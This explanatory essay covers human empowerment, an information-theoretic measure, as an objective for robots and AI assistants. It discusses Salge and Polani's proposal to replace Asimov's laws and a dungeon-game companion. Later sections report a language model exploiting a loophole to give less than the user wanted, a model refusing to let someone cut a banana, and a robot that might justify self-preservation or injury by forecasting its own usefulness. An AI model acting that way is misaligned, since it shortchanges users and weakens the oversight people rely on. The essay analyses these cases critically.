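# Human empowerment as the objective of an assisting agent

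## What empowerment measures and why an assistant might maximise it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In the terms of information theory, the world is modelled as a communication channel, with the agent's possible actions as the input and the states that follow as the output, and empowerment is the most information that channel could carry. An agent whose actions all lead to the same outcome has zero empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a general-purpose drive for organisms and robots. Researchers in robotics and AI safety have since adopted human empowerment, the same quantity calculated for a person's actions, as an objective for assistants, which then act to increase it.

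### The unknown goal

The attraction of maximising empowerment is easiest to see when a robot works beside a person without knowing what the person wants. The usual approach is to guess from a list of candidate goals, each with a probability. Whenever the person acts, the robot multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that action would be for someone pursuing that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. It helps with the most probable goal. If the list omits the true goal, rescaling concentrates the probability on whichever candidate resembles the true goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of error with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person is heading for C, but the robot settles on B and helps with the wrong door, a mistake that leaving C off the list is enough to cause.

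This also happens on real hardware. The appendix to *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user steering a robot arm towards a drawer when the robot's list of possible goals contains only a notepad and some tape. The notepad was next to the drawer, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the notepad. It did not return control, and the user and robot ended in deadlock. If each push of the joystick were three times as probable from a user who wanted the notepad as from one who wanted the tape, five pushes would raise the robot's estimated probability of the notepad from 50 to 99.6 per cent.

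This argument against guessing is weaker than it was. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model to propose new candidate goals as the scene changes, and their robot hands back control when the person's input points away from every goal on the list. Eleven of their twelve participants preferred this system to the alternatives. But they report that most existing systems still work from a fixed list. Another system in the study uses a foundation model but commits to a single guess, and it irritated people because it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Handing back control is a safe way to fail, but it leaves the person without help when their goal is unusual.

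In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise a more basic worry about assistance games, a standard formal model of a helper unsure what a person wants. These games assume that the person has a true utility function and that the helper can identify it. But people's goals change, and their behaviour may never provide enough evidence to identify those goals. Heitzig and Potham therefore prefer a goal-agnostic assistant, one that holds no belief about which goal the person has.

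Du and colleagues' robot with the doors can be goal-agnostic in this sense. It looks for doors that would let the person do more. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens B and C. The person can then end up in any of three places, counting the room they started in, and the robot has helped without knowing which one they had in mind.

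### From actions to bits

Measuring "what the person can do" starts with the perception-action loop. At each time step, an agent senses something about the world and chooses an action in response. The action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next sensor reading. In the companion paper *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv cut the loop's link from sensor to action and imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they compare the cut to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

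The cut matters because actions can correlate with an outcome without influencing it. If someone always fetches an umbrella before it rains, their actions correlate strongly with the weather but have no effect on it. To find out what the actions cause, one has to set them independently of everything else and observe what follows.

The remaining ingredients are standard, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first years, set them out in order. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

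H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits; an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Subtracting it gives the mutual information,

I(X ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the average number of bits that X tells about Y. It is symmetric, so Y tells just as much about X. Mutual information depends on the channel, meaning the probabilities p(y | x) that link input to output, and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

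C = max over p(x) of I(X ; Y).

Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages reliably. It depends only on the channel and, unlike mutual information, has a direction, because it assumes complete control over the input.

Empowerment is the capacity of one particular channel. Write s for the present state and T for the horizon, the number of steps one looks ahead. The 2005 definition is then

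E(s) = max over p(a_1, …, a_T | s) of I(A_1, …, A_T ; S_T | s).

Here A_1 to A_T are the agent's actions and S_T is what the agent finds after taking them. The actions are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. For Klyubin and colleagues, S_T was the agent's own sensor reading, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have that control if you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly. Work on assistance usually uses the state of the world as S_T instead.

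In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many distinct end states the agent can reach. Each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so H(S_T | A_1, …, A_T) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S_T). This entropy is largest when all reachable end states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one action sequence for each end state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. With N reachable end states, the maximum is log2 N.

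### A person on a grid

For example, a person on a square grid can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and the state is the person's position. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell (left then right has the same result as staying put twice), so the person can reach only 13 cells. Klyubin and colleagues show that empowerment over T steps on an open grid is log2(2T² + 2T + 1).

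| Where the person stands | Steps ahead | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immovable boxes on all four sides | any number | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same, after a robot moves one box away | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner of the grid | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |

The trapped person has five actions but no influence, because all five end in the same cell. If a robot shifts one box, the person can choose between two cells, which is one bit. Shifting the second box adds only 0.58 bits, the third 0.42 and the fourth 0.32. The gains shrink because the measure is logarithmic, so each further bit requires twice as many outcomes. The measure therefore gives the most weight to taking someone from one option to two. Small obstructions in open space barely change the score. Next to a single immovable box, an agent looking five steps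 ahead loses 3 of its 61 cells, and its score falls from 5.93 bits to 5.86.

Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average path to everywhere else in the maze. A person standing in such a cell has, on average, less far to walk to their destination, even though the calculation doesn't specify one. The relation is only rough. Salge and colleagues point out that something just beyond the number of steps considered can overturn it, and that nobody had characterised the worlds in which it holds.

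Counting the cells a person can reach is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the robot has moved one box, but the exit now has a sticky door that opens on only half of the person's attempts. Staying put always leaves the person in the same cell, while trying the door leaves them in either cell with equal probability. If they chose between the two actions by tossing a coin, the uncertainty about where they end up would be 0.81 bits, of which 0.50 would remain for someone who knew the action, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. It is highest when the person tries the door two times in five, which gives 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. An exit that works half the time therefore gives about a third as much empowerment as one that always works. In larger problems, the iterative Blahut-Arimoto algorithm searches for the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information.

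### Having an option and using it

Nobody expects a trapped person to try the door two times in five. That mixture is what Du and colleagues call the probing distribution: it enters the calculation of the score and never generates behaviour directly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the same point about the people an assistant serves. The maximising distribution is a device for scoring the state and does not model what the human will do. (The early papers do allow another reading, as the mixture of actions an agent should follow if it wanted to imprint as much information as possible on its own sensors. Someone who only wants to get out of the box has no reason to want that.)

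Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a cliff to explain the difference between having an option and using it. An agent that maximises its own empowerment might prefer a spot from which it could jump off, but it does not jump. On the grid, an agent at the edge has five possible outcomes one step ahead, including the bottom of the cliff, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. If a wall replaces the drop, the agent has four outcomes and 2 bits, so the option to jump adds 0.32 bits.

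The agent predicts the state each action would lead to, computes the empowerment of that state, and takes the action with the highest result. If falling off an edge would break the agent, every action at the bottom would have the same effect, so its empowerment there would be zero and it stays at the top. When its footing is unreliable, it also keeps a little way back from the edge, because it can't be sure of not falling.

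In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of which has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never chooses to leave. This is true of channel capacity, but their experiments use a related quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. A key that the agent never uses does not increase its effective empowerment.

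### From one agent's drive to another agent's help

Klyubin and colleagues originally developed empowerment as a drive that could guide a single organism when it had no specific task, not as an objective for an assistant. They argued that evolution gives sparse feedback, much of it in the form of death, so a creature would benefit from a local signal of how good its present situation is. They saw sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as examples of having more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where a good rule is to seek positions that leave you many possible moves. They summarised the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues gave the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

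Empowerment had some striking successes as a drive for a single agent. Salge and Polani recount simulations in which it alone balances a pendulum and keeps a bicycle upright, with no reward for doing either, because upright positions combine control with predictability. But Salge and colleagues note that a machine that maximises empowerment will not go to a state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered. The machine gathers options but has no reason to use them. A robot that gathers options for itself may also not be what people want near them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give optimal agents' tendency to acquire power as one reason AI safety needs a measure of power.

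Human empowerment uses the same formula, but the actions in the channel are the person's, A_H. The robot's policy, pi_R, is part of the environment that determines how those actions affect later states. The robot chooses its own actions, A_R, by their effect on the capacity of the person's channel. When the robot pulled the box away from the trapped person, the person gained the bit of empowerment.

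When a robot maximises a person's empowerment instead of its own, it still has no reason to use the options it creates, but the person does. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, but it would need to know where they were going. It could also clear the hallway and let them walk. Du and colleagues favour clearing the hallway because it leaves the person in charge of the outcome. In their simulations, this approach got people to their goals more reliably than inferring the goals did when the list of possible goals was long or wrong, though it took more steps.

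The robot's objective does not account for which options matter to the person. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, which they consider a central part of what power means. The grid example supports their objection, because the cell that holds what the person came for adds exactly as much to the score as any other cell.

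## The proposal to use empowerment in place of the Three Laws of Robotics

In a 2017 paper, Salge and Polani proposed that human empowerment, together with two related quantities, could guide real robots the way Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics guide fictional ones. They had first suggested the core of this idea in 2014, in a paper with Cornelius Glackin for a workshop in Freiburg. In the University of Hertfordshire's announcement, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), Polani says the idea started when they were toying with empowerment in more complicated situations and noticed that it might address several of the goals behind the laws.

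### The trouble with putting the laws into words

Asimov set out the laws in a 1942 story, "Runaround". In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov thought the Three Laws contained little new, because people want any tool to be safe, to do what its user wants and to survive the work. Salge and Polani want robots to have the same properties, but they object to expressing them in language.

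The first part of the objection is that a robot's sensors give it a view of the world very unlike a person's. Nothing in that view corresponds in any simple way to "harm", so the robot can't tell what harm is and therefore can't avoid causing it. The second part is that the laws are open to interpretation, which would be a problem even for a robot that understood English as well as people do. Lawyers argue in court about what counts as harm, and people have spent decades interpreting the short amendments to the US constitution. Asimov's robots keep finding readings of the laws that nobody expected. The Second Law is the most demanding, because a robot must be able to interpret any order it is given before it can obey.

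Simple mechanical rules avoid the ambiguity but can stop a robot when it needs to act. Many robots stop when they meet resistance, so as not to crush anyone. Salge points out in the Hertfordshire announcement that a robot sometimes ought to move, for example to clear a person's escape route or to block someone from stepping into danger. A kill switch has the same weakness if somebody presses it while the robot is doing something vital.

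Salge and Polani say that their proposal is not a complete and sufficient account of ethical behaviour for robots, and they treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job. They want to capture the intuitions that make people agree with the laws, and don't expect to reproduce the exact behaviour that the laws would require. In a press release from the paper's publisher, *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), Salge says only that empowerment "might form an important part" of how robots behave ethically.

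### Three channels

Each of the three quantities is a channel capacity, calculated just as before. They differ in whose actions form the input and whose sensors register the output. If S_H is what the person's sensors register at the end of the horizon, and S_R is what the robot's sensors register, then

human empowerment = max over p(A_H) of I(A_H ; S_H),

transfer empowerment = max over p(A_H) of I(A_H ; S_R),

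robot empowerment = max over p(A_R) of I(A_R ; S_R).

| Law | Quantity that stands in for it | Input | Output | Behaviour it should encourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human empowerment | Person's actions | Person's sensors | Protecting the person and keeping out of their way |
| Second | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions | Robot's sensors | Staying within the person's influence and responding reliably |
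| Third | Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Staying in working order |

In all three cases it is the robot that acts on the score.

Human empowerment can stand in for the First Law because death removes all of a person's options and injury usually removes some. It also covers harm through inaction, because a person's predicted empowerment is lower if the robot leaves a threat in place than if it removes it. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge remarks that the robots in one of Asimov's books end up putting people in some kind of safe container. A rule against harm permits that. Human empowerment improves on the law in this respect, because someone in a container can do very little, so a robot maximising their empowerment would try to let them out.

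The match with the Second Law is much looser. Transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot perceives, not whether the robot obeys spoken orders. Suppose a person on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put, and the robot copies each move. The robot's position then shows which of the five actions the person took, so transfer empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. If the robot ignores the person, transfer empowerment is zero. But a robot that always goes left when the person goes right, and forward when the person goes back, also scores 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the calculation does not depend on how the robot's actions match the person's, so long as the robot responds consistently. They hope the person would learn the pattern and start using their own movements as gestures to command the robot.

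### What the robots do in simulation

Salge and Polani computed the three quantities in simple two-dimensional worlds containing a person, a robot and obstacles. They mapped the value of each quantity at every position the robot might occupy. A robot driven by one of these quantities would move towards positions where its value is higher.

In the simulation of human empowerment, a laser keeps the person from passing, but the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, because the person can then walk past. This is true only when the person is close enough to cross the barrier within the time horizon, so the robot has a reason to block the laser only as the person approaches. The robot calculates how many places the person can reach, and this number changes as the person moves. It has no representation of the person's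 intention, although its behavior would look to an observer like a response to one.

The same map has low values right around the person, where the robot's body would be an obstacle. The values are constant far from the person, where nothing the robot does affects the person.

A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would have the awkward side effect of avoiding people. In these simulations, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when it comes too close to the person, and a robot that is off has no empowerment. The robot can keep less distance when it predicts the person's movements better. Salge and Polani compared two models of the person's next three steps, each with 2,000 random trajectories. With the more accurate model, in which the person headed for the upper left, the boundary between safe and unsafe positions was sharper, and the robot could stay close as long as it kept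 to the side the person was walking away from. Even so, robot empowerment gives the robot no reason to approach people unless they can do something for it, such as repair it.

Transfer empowerment supplies the missing attraction. On its map, a faint ring of higher values surrounds the person at the shutdown distance. When the robot is on this ring, one step by the person determines whether it can move at all, so the person has influence over it, though only by switching it off. The second simulation is closer to what one would want from an assistant. The robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a direct line of sight, and the high values spread across all the places from which it can see the person, except those close enough to trigger the shutdown. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity", meaning that the robot has to be where the person's actions can affect it but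 need not be nearby.

### Which way the influence should run

One could also calculate transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the robot's actions to the person's sensors. This too would keep the robot from wandering off, because it would have to stay where it could affect the person. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction for two reasons.

The more practical reason is that this direction requires the robot to adapt rather than the person. A person's actions can affect the robot's sensors directly, as when the person pushes a chair and the robot sees it move. They can also do so through the robot's own reactions, as when the robot sees a gesture, moves in response and senses its new position. The robot can strengthen this second route by reacting more consistently. If the calculation ran from the robot's actions to the person's senses, the second route would pass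 through the person's reactions, and the score would rise if the person responded more predictably to the robot. The robot cannot optimise those responses, and the person should not have to optimise them for the robot.

The other reason is that control over a shared part of the world is limited. If a switch has two positions and the person alone decides its final position, the person has one bit of influence over it and the robot has none. If the robot takes over the switch, it gains that bit and the person loses it. Salge and Polani found this in their maps, where the ring of higher transfer empowerment lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop. A robot that maximises its influence over the person's sensors has an incentive to take such control from the person, while one that maximises the person's influence over its own sensors has an incentive to give the person control.

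This seems right, and it counts against the most detailed test of the combined proposal, which used the reverse direction.

### A companion in a dungeon

That test was a computer game. In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion for the player of a simple dungeon game. (NPCs are non-player characters, the ones that software controls.) They wanted a companion that would be useful in games its designers had not foreseen, so they gave it no script and no goal. It looked two of its own moves ahead and chose the action with the highest expected value of

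0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment,

where transfer empowerment ran from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. The player, the companion and their enemies took turns to move one square, shoot or do nothing. The enemies chased or shot at whoever was closest.

Much of the hoped-for behavior emerged. The companion killed enemies that were about to kill the player, even when those enemies did not threaten the companion. It could also save the player by stepping into the line of fire. It tended to stand diagonally next to the player, close enough to help but out of the way of the player's moves.

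A drive to preserve itself was not enough to make the companion follow the player through a narrow corridor between two rooms. Inside the corridor it could only move forwards or back, which lowered its own empowerment. Guided by its own empowerment alone, it would have stayed in the middle of the first room while the player walked off. Transfer empowerment made the places near the player more valuable, so the companion followed. Salge and Polani describe an earlier experiment in which a physical robot also avoided narrow passages, and the engineers programmed its following behaviour by hand.

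Other failures required changes to the model. The companion "was also very afraid of you", Salge told Quanta Magazine. It kept out of the player's line of fire because it assumed the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust function". Before working out its expected score, the companion now discards any player action that has more than a set probability of reducing the companion's own empowerment to zero. With this change, it stopped fleeing. They regard some such coordination as strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. This is a concession, because the method was meant to work from the mechanics of the world alone, and the companion now also needs a belief about the player's character, though still not about the player's goal.

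The other, worse failure was that the companion did not protect the player from most injuries. If the player had ten health points, losing the first eight or nine made no difference to what they could do over the next two moves. The companion sometimes even shot the player, because shooting and not shooting had the same score. To make injury matter sooner, the revised model gives each action a probability of success equal to the player's current health divided by their maximum health. A player with four points out of ten succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and a failed action has the same result as doing nothing. Each wound then lowers the player's empowerment, so the companion acts to prevent it.

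The tests by Guckelsberger and colleagues aren't strong evidence. They designed each situation to test one duty of a companion, watched what happened and judged whether it looked right. They didn't test whether people would enjoy playing alongside the companion, leaving that to later work. In their 2018 follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean*, they expect the method to produce sensible behaviour in games where getting closer to the goal also brings more options, as when a player collects weapons or builds up an army. They think this is true of most games. In the same paper, they also used the method in reverse, to create enemies that try to reduce the player's empowerment.

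### The weights

In the companion's score, one bit of the player's empowerment counts as much as two and a half bits of the companion's own. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment. They set the weight on transfer empowerment to 0.3, the lowest value at which they report that the companion follows the player through the corridor. They warn that the same weights might fail in another game.

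The effect of these weights is clearest when two enemies threaten the companion and the player at once. When the player would only be wounded, the companion escaped first, let the player take the hit, and then came back to kill the player's attacker. When the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. Some invented figures show how a single formula can give both results. Suppose the companion's death would reduce its own empowerment by 3 bits and transfer empowerment by 1 bit, so that the total falls by 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. A wound that reduces the player's empowerment by 1 bit lowers the total by only 0.5, so the companion saves itself. If the player would die, losing 3 bits of empowerment and the 1 bit of transfer empowerment, the total falls by 1.8, so the companion sacrifices itself. If the weights were instead 0.3 for the player and 0.4 for the companion,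 the companion's death would lower the total by 1.5 and the player's by 1.2, so the companion would let the player die.

Salge and Polani defend the companion's decision to save itself when the player faces only a wound. This choice breaks the order of the Three Laws, but a player might well accept a small injury to keep the companion. They add a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Taken literally, the First Law forbids the scratch, though most people would probably prefer it to losing every robot.

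Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking like Asimov's as an alternative to weights. Under such a ranking, the robot would maximise human empowerment and use the other two quantities only to break ties. They object that two actions will nearly always differ at least slightly in their effect on human empowerment, so the robot would almost never use the other two quantities. It would accept its own destruction to increase the person's empowerment by a hundredth of a bit.

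That argument is convincing when the scores vary continuously and the robot can always find some small improvement, but less so for some of their own examples. In the laser simulation, a robot far from the person has no effect on the person's score, so transfer empowerment would decide what the robot does, exactly when a designer would want it to. Exact ties are also common on a grid where every score is the logarithm of a whole number. A designer could treat any difference below a tenth of a bit as a tie, but that threshold would be as arbitrary as a weight. Guckelsberger and colleagues, including Salge, had suggested a ranking as one way to avoid tuning the weights.

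Asimov's robots don't follow a strict ranking either. In "Runaround", as retold in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), people on Mercury send a robot to fetch fuel that they badly need. It senses danger at the fuel pool and ends up running in circles around it. If the Second Law, to obey orders, always outranked the Third, to protect itself, the robot would have gone in. Instead, it behaves as if it were adding up weighted terms, and it gets stuck where they balance.

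### Whether one quantity could do the work of three

Salge and Polani suggest a way to avoid weighting human, robot and transfer empowerment against each other. People build robots to increase their own options. A robot that keeps itself working can help its owner next week, and a robot that responds to its owner extends what the owner can do. Because both benefit the person, Salge and Polani conjecture that self-preservation and responsiveness would emerge from maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon. Robot empowerment and transfer empowerment would then be short-term substitutes for that calculation. The same calculation would settle the trade-off between preventing a scratch and keeping the robots, because a world without robots would leave people with fewer options, and more injuries, for a long time.

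They did not test the conjecture, which depends on several conditions. One is that the robot would have to predict its own future usefulness. Human empowerment treats the robot's behaviour as part of the environment, so losing the robot lowers the score only if the robot's model of the future includes it opening doors and responding to gestures. If the model predicts that the robot will stand idle from tomorrow, its destruction does not lower the person's score. Predicting the robot's usefulness is difficult with the 2017 version of the measure, which fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so neither the person nor the robot can react along the way.

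The robot would also need good forecasts over the whole period. Salge and Polani note that uncertainty reduces empowerment, whether it comes from the world or from errors in the robot's model. If the forecast becomes vague enough, the person's predicted influence on the distant future will be close to zero whatever the robot does today, so looking far ahead will no longer give the robot a reason to protect itself or do anything else. They acknowledge that the method in its present form is best suited to short-term interactions.

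Responsiveness is the weakest part of the conjecture. Salge and Polani observe that if the person could sense everything the robot senses, human empowerment would already include the influence that transfer empowerment measures. Transfer empowerment could then never exceed human empowerment, because any information that reached the robot's sensors would also reach the person's. But increasing human empowerment need not increase transfer empowerment. A robot might give a person many more options by unlocking every door in the building and then ignore the person completely. Obedience would emerge only if responding to the person were among the best ways to add to their options. The definition doesn't guarantee this, though it may often be true, since a capable robot that does what a person asks greatly increases what that person can do.

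Self-preservation is more plausible, and it would be sensibly limited, since a robot that was no use to anyone would have no reason to protect itself. A very useful robot would have a strong reason to do so, and might injure someone now because of what it expects to do for people later. A real robot would be relying on its own forecast of its importance, whereas in the thought experiment injuring someone seems harmless because the injury is a scratch and the consequences are certain. Despite its faults, the First Law doesn't let a robot use its future usefulness to justify injuring someone.

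### Verbal rules after language models

Of the arguments against verbal rules, the claim that robots can't understand them has aged worst. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote roboticists who said in 2009 that they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Now a programmer only has to put the text of the laws in front of a request to a language model. Sermanet and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old by late 2026. They showed it situations, some based on hospital records of injuries, and asked whether a given instruction would violate the laws. Its answers matched people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable 85.1 per cent of the time. When it was given no rules and asked only whether the instruction was undesirable, the figure was 83.6 per cent, so the model evidently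 had a workable idea of harm without the laws.

Part of Salge and Polani's argument still holds, because understanding the words of a law doesn't settle what the law should cover. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery if it took the First Law literally, because surgery injures the patient. They had a language model search for such cases and amend the laws to deal with them. The amended laws handle surgery by requiring the robot to minimise harm, but they agreed with people on 81.5 to 83.3 per cent of the full set of questions, less often than Asimov's originals did. (The same procedure did improve several other sets of rules.) In live trials, a model with a longer list of rules refused to let someone cut a banana because it was fragile. This was clearly a mistake, which a better model would presumably avoid. The model also objected to cutting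 an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues don't count this as an error, because people disagree about eggs. They conclude that no perfect constitution exists.

Loopholes also remain, and understanding may even make them easier to find. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told language models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one. When asked separately what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time. Some of the other models gave more, and the models in the study are now old. The experiment also depended on giving the model a goal that conflicted with the user's. But the Three Laws create such a conflict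 whenever an order would put the robot at risk, because its duty to protect itself gives it a motive to read the order narrowly.

A measure in bits has no ambiguous words for a robot to exploit, but it can still leave out harms. The companion that took health from its own player was correctly maximising its score, which left out this obvious harm. People can also still dispute meaning when they choose which of the person's sensors to include in the calculation, since that choice determines which of the person's abilities the robot will protect. The formula did allow Guckelsberger and colleagues to trace the fault: the companion looked only two moves ahead, and the wounds made no difference to the score that soon. To fix it, they had to decide how much a wound should limit what a person can do, which they could not derive from the formula.

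## Specifying the channel from the person's actions to the world

The instruction "maximise the person's empowerment" is incomplete, because the formula gives the capacity of a channel without specifying the channel. Two engineers could follow it and build robots that behave quite differently. To build the same robot, they would have to agree on how the robot's own behaviour enters the calculation, whether the person can react to events during the T steps, and whether the score reflects the best the person could do or what the person actually does.

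### The robot's place in the channel

Salge and Polani treat the robot as part of the person's environment, so the robot lowers the channel's capacity when it interferes unpredictably and can raise that capacity when it reacts reliably.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put this into a formula. Let P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the person does a_H and the robot does a_R. The robot picks its action with probability pi_R(a_R | s). Averaging over the robot's possible actions leaves a channel whose only input is the person's action:

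p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ over a_R of pi_R(a_R | s) P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).

Human empowerment is the capacity of this channel, so it depends on the robot's policy as well as on the state.

Suppose a person in bed has two buttons, one to raise a blind and one to lower it. Each button sends a signal through a robot, which either relays it or replaces it with the other button's signal.

| The robot relays the signal faithfully | Uncertainty about the blind for someone who knows which button the person pressed | Human empowerment |
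|---|---|---|
| always | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 99 times in 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With an error rate of one in ten, the person loses almost half their influence. A robot that maximises this score therefore has a strong reason to be consistent, though one that swaps every signal also scores 1 bit.

In the formula, the person and the robot act at the same moment, so the robot's action can depend on the state but not on the person's current action. The robot responds to a gesture one step later, when the gesture has become part of the state. With a one-step horizon, the score would leave out all such responses.

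The averaging also assumes that the person does not know in advance whether the robot will swap the signal. If they knew, they could choose the button accordingly and always control the blind. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines its score by averaging over the robot's action, but trains the robot on a reward that takes the robot's current action as given. The two agree if the robot always does the same thing in the same state. If the robot swaps half the signals at random, however, the averaged score is 0 bits, while the score that takes the robot's action as given is 1 bit, because each press has a definite effect once the robot's action is known. The 1-bit score is right only if the person can see the robot's choice before pressing. Otherwise, the reward ignores unpredictability that the definition penalises. This could matter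 in practice because the paper trains the robot with soft actor-critic, which encourages a policy to stay somewhat random.

### Scoring the state instead

Du and colleagues use a simpler method that rewards the robot for the person's empowerment in their current state, in addition to any other reward, such as one for avoiding collisions. The robot can increase this reward by changing the state, for example by moving a block out of the way. But the empowerment term does not include the robot's policy, so the designer has to decide separately what the robot does during the future steps in the calculation.

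In one example, only the robot can open a heavy door between two rooms, and it does so whenever the person walks up to it. If the channel includes the robot's policy and the horizon is long enough, the person can reach both rooms, so starting with the door closed doesn't lower their empowerment score. If the calculation instead assumes the robot stays still, a closed door cuts the person off from one room, and the score rises only when the robot props the door open. A designer who scores states in this second way should expect the robot to leave doors open, because the score doesn't include the help it could give later.

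The channel can also be specified without holding the robot still. In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. The person cannot move the blocks, so any variety in the blocks' positions would come from the robot but still count towards the person's score. In their other experiment, a person and a software copilot steer the same simulated spacecraft, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this couples the two agents' empowerment. The score is high when the craft is easy to steer, regardless of which agent is steering it.

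Scoring the state alone has a practical advantage, because the designer can score each state before the robot has learned anything. When the score includes the robot's policy, a state has no fixed value, and every change in the robot's behaviour changes the quantity the robot is trying to increase.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat other agents' actions as interference, like a conversation at the next table. In the simplest case, where an agent tries to influence a single quantity such as its own position, its empowerment is

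½ log2(1 + signal / (noise + interference)),

where the signal is the variation that the agent can produce and the interference is the variation that the others produce. With a signal of 15 and noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits. Interference of 4 reduces this to 1 bit. To set the level of interference, Shah and colleagues assume that every agent varies its actions so as to have as much influence as possible over its own future, given what the others are doing.

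An "altruistic" agent picks the action that leads to the state where another agent's empowerment is highest, assuming that everyone else does nothing during that step. It can help by improving the other agent's situation, but its later actions appear in the channel only as interference, so it gains nothing by responding to what the other agent does. This seems a reasonable model of strangers sharing a crowded space but a poor model of an assistant.

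### Looking before acting

The 2005 definition is open-loop, so it can miss control that the person clearly has. For example, a door might have two lamps and two buttons. One randomly chosen lamp lights up, and the door opens only if the person presses the matching button. The lamp then goes out, so the possible final states differ only in whether the door is open.

If the person commits to a button before the lamp lights up, the door opens half the time whichever button they choose. The uncertainty about the door is 1 bit whether or not we know which button they chose, so a press fixed in advance shares 0 bits of information with the door's final state. A person who looks at the lamp before choosing a button can choose whether the door opens.

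Measuring this control requires using strategies instead of presses as the channel's inputs. A strategy assigns a button to each lamp, and there are four: always left, always right, always the matching button, and always the wrong one. If the person chooses between the last two with equal probability, the door's final state shows which they chose, so the channel carries 1 bit. Someone who learns only that the person pressed the left button still can't tell whether the door opened, because that depends on whether the press matched the lamp.

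Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most work on empowerment had used only the open-loop version. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, because the person could work out in advance everything they would see. The open-loop and closed-loop versions differ when the world is uncertain, and a robot whose next move the person cannot foresee is one source of uncertainty.

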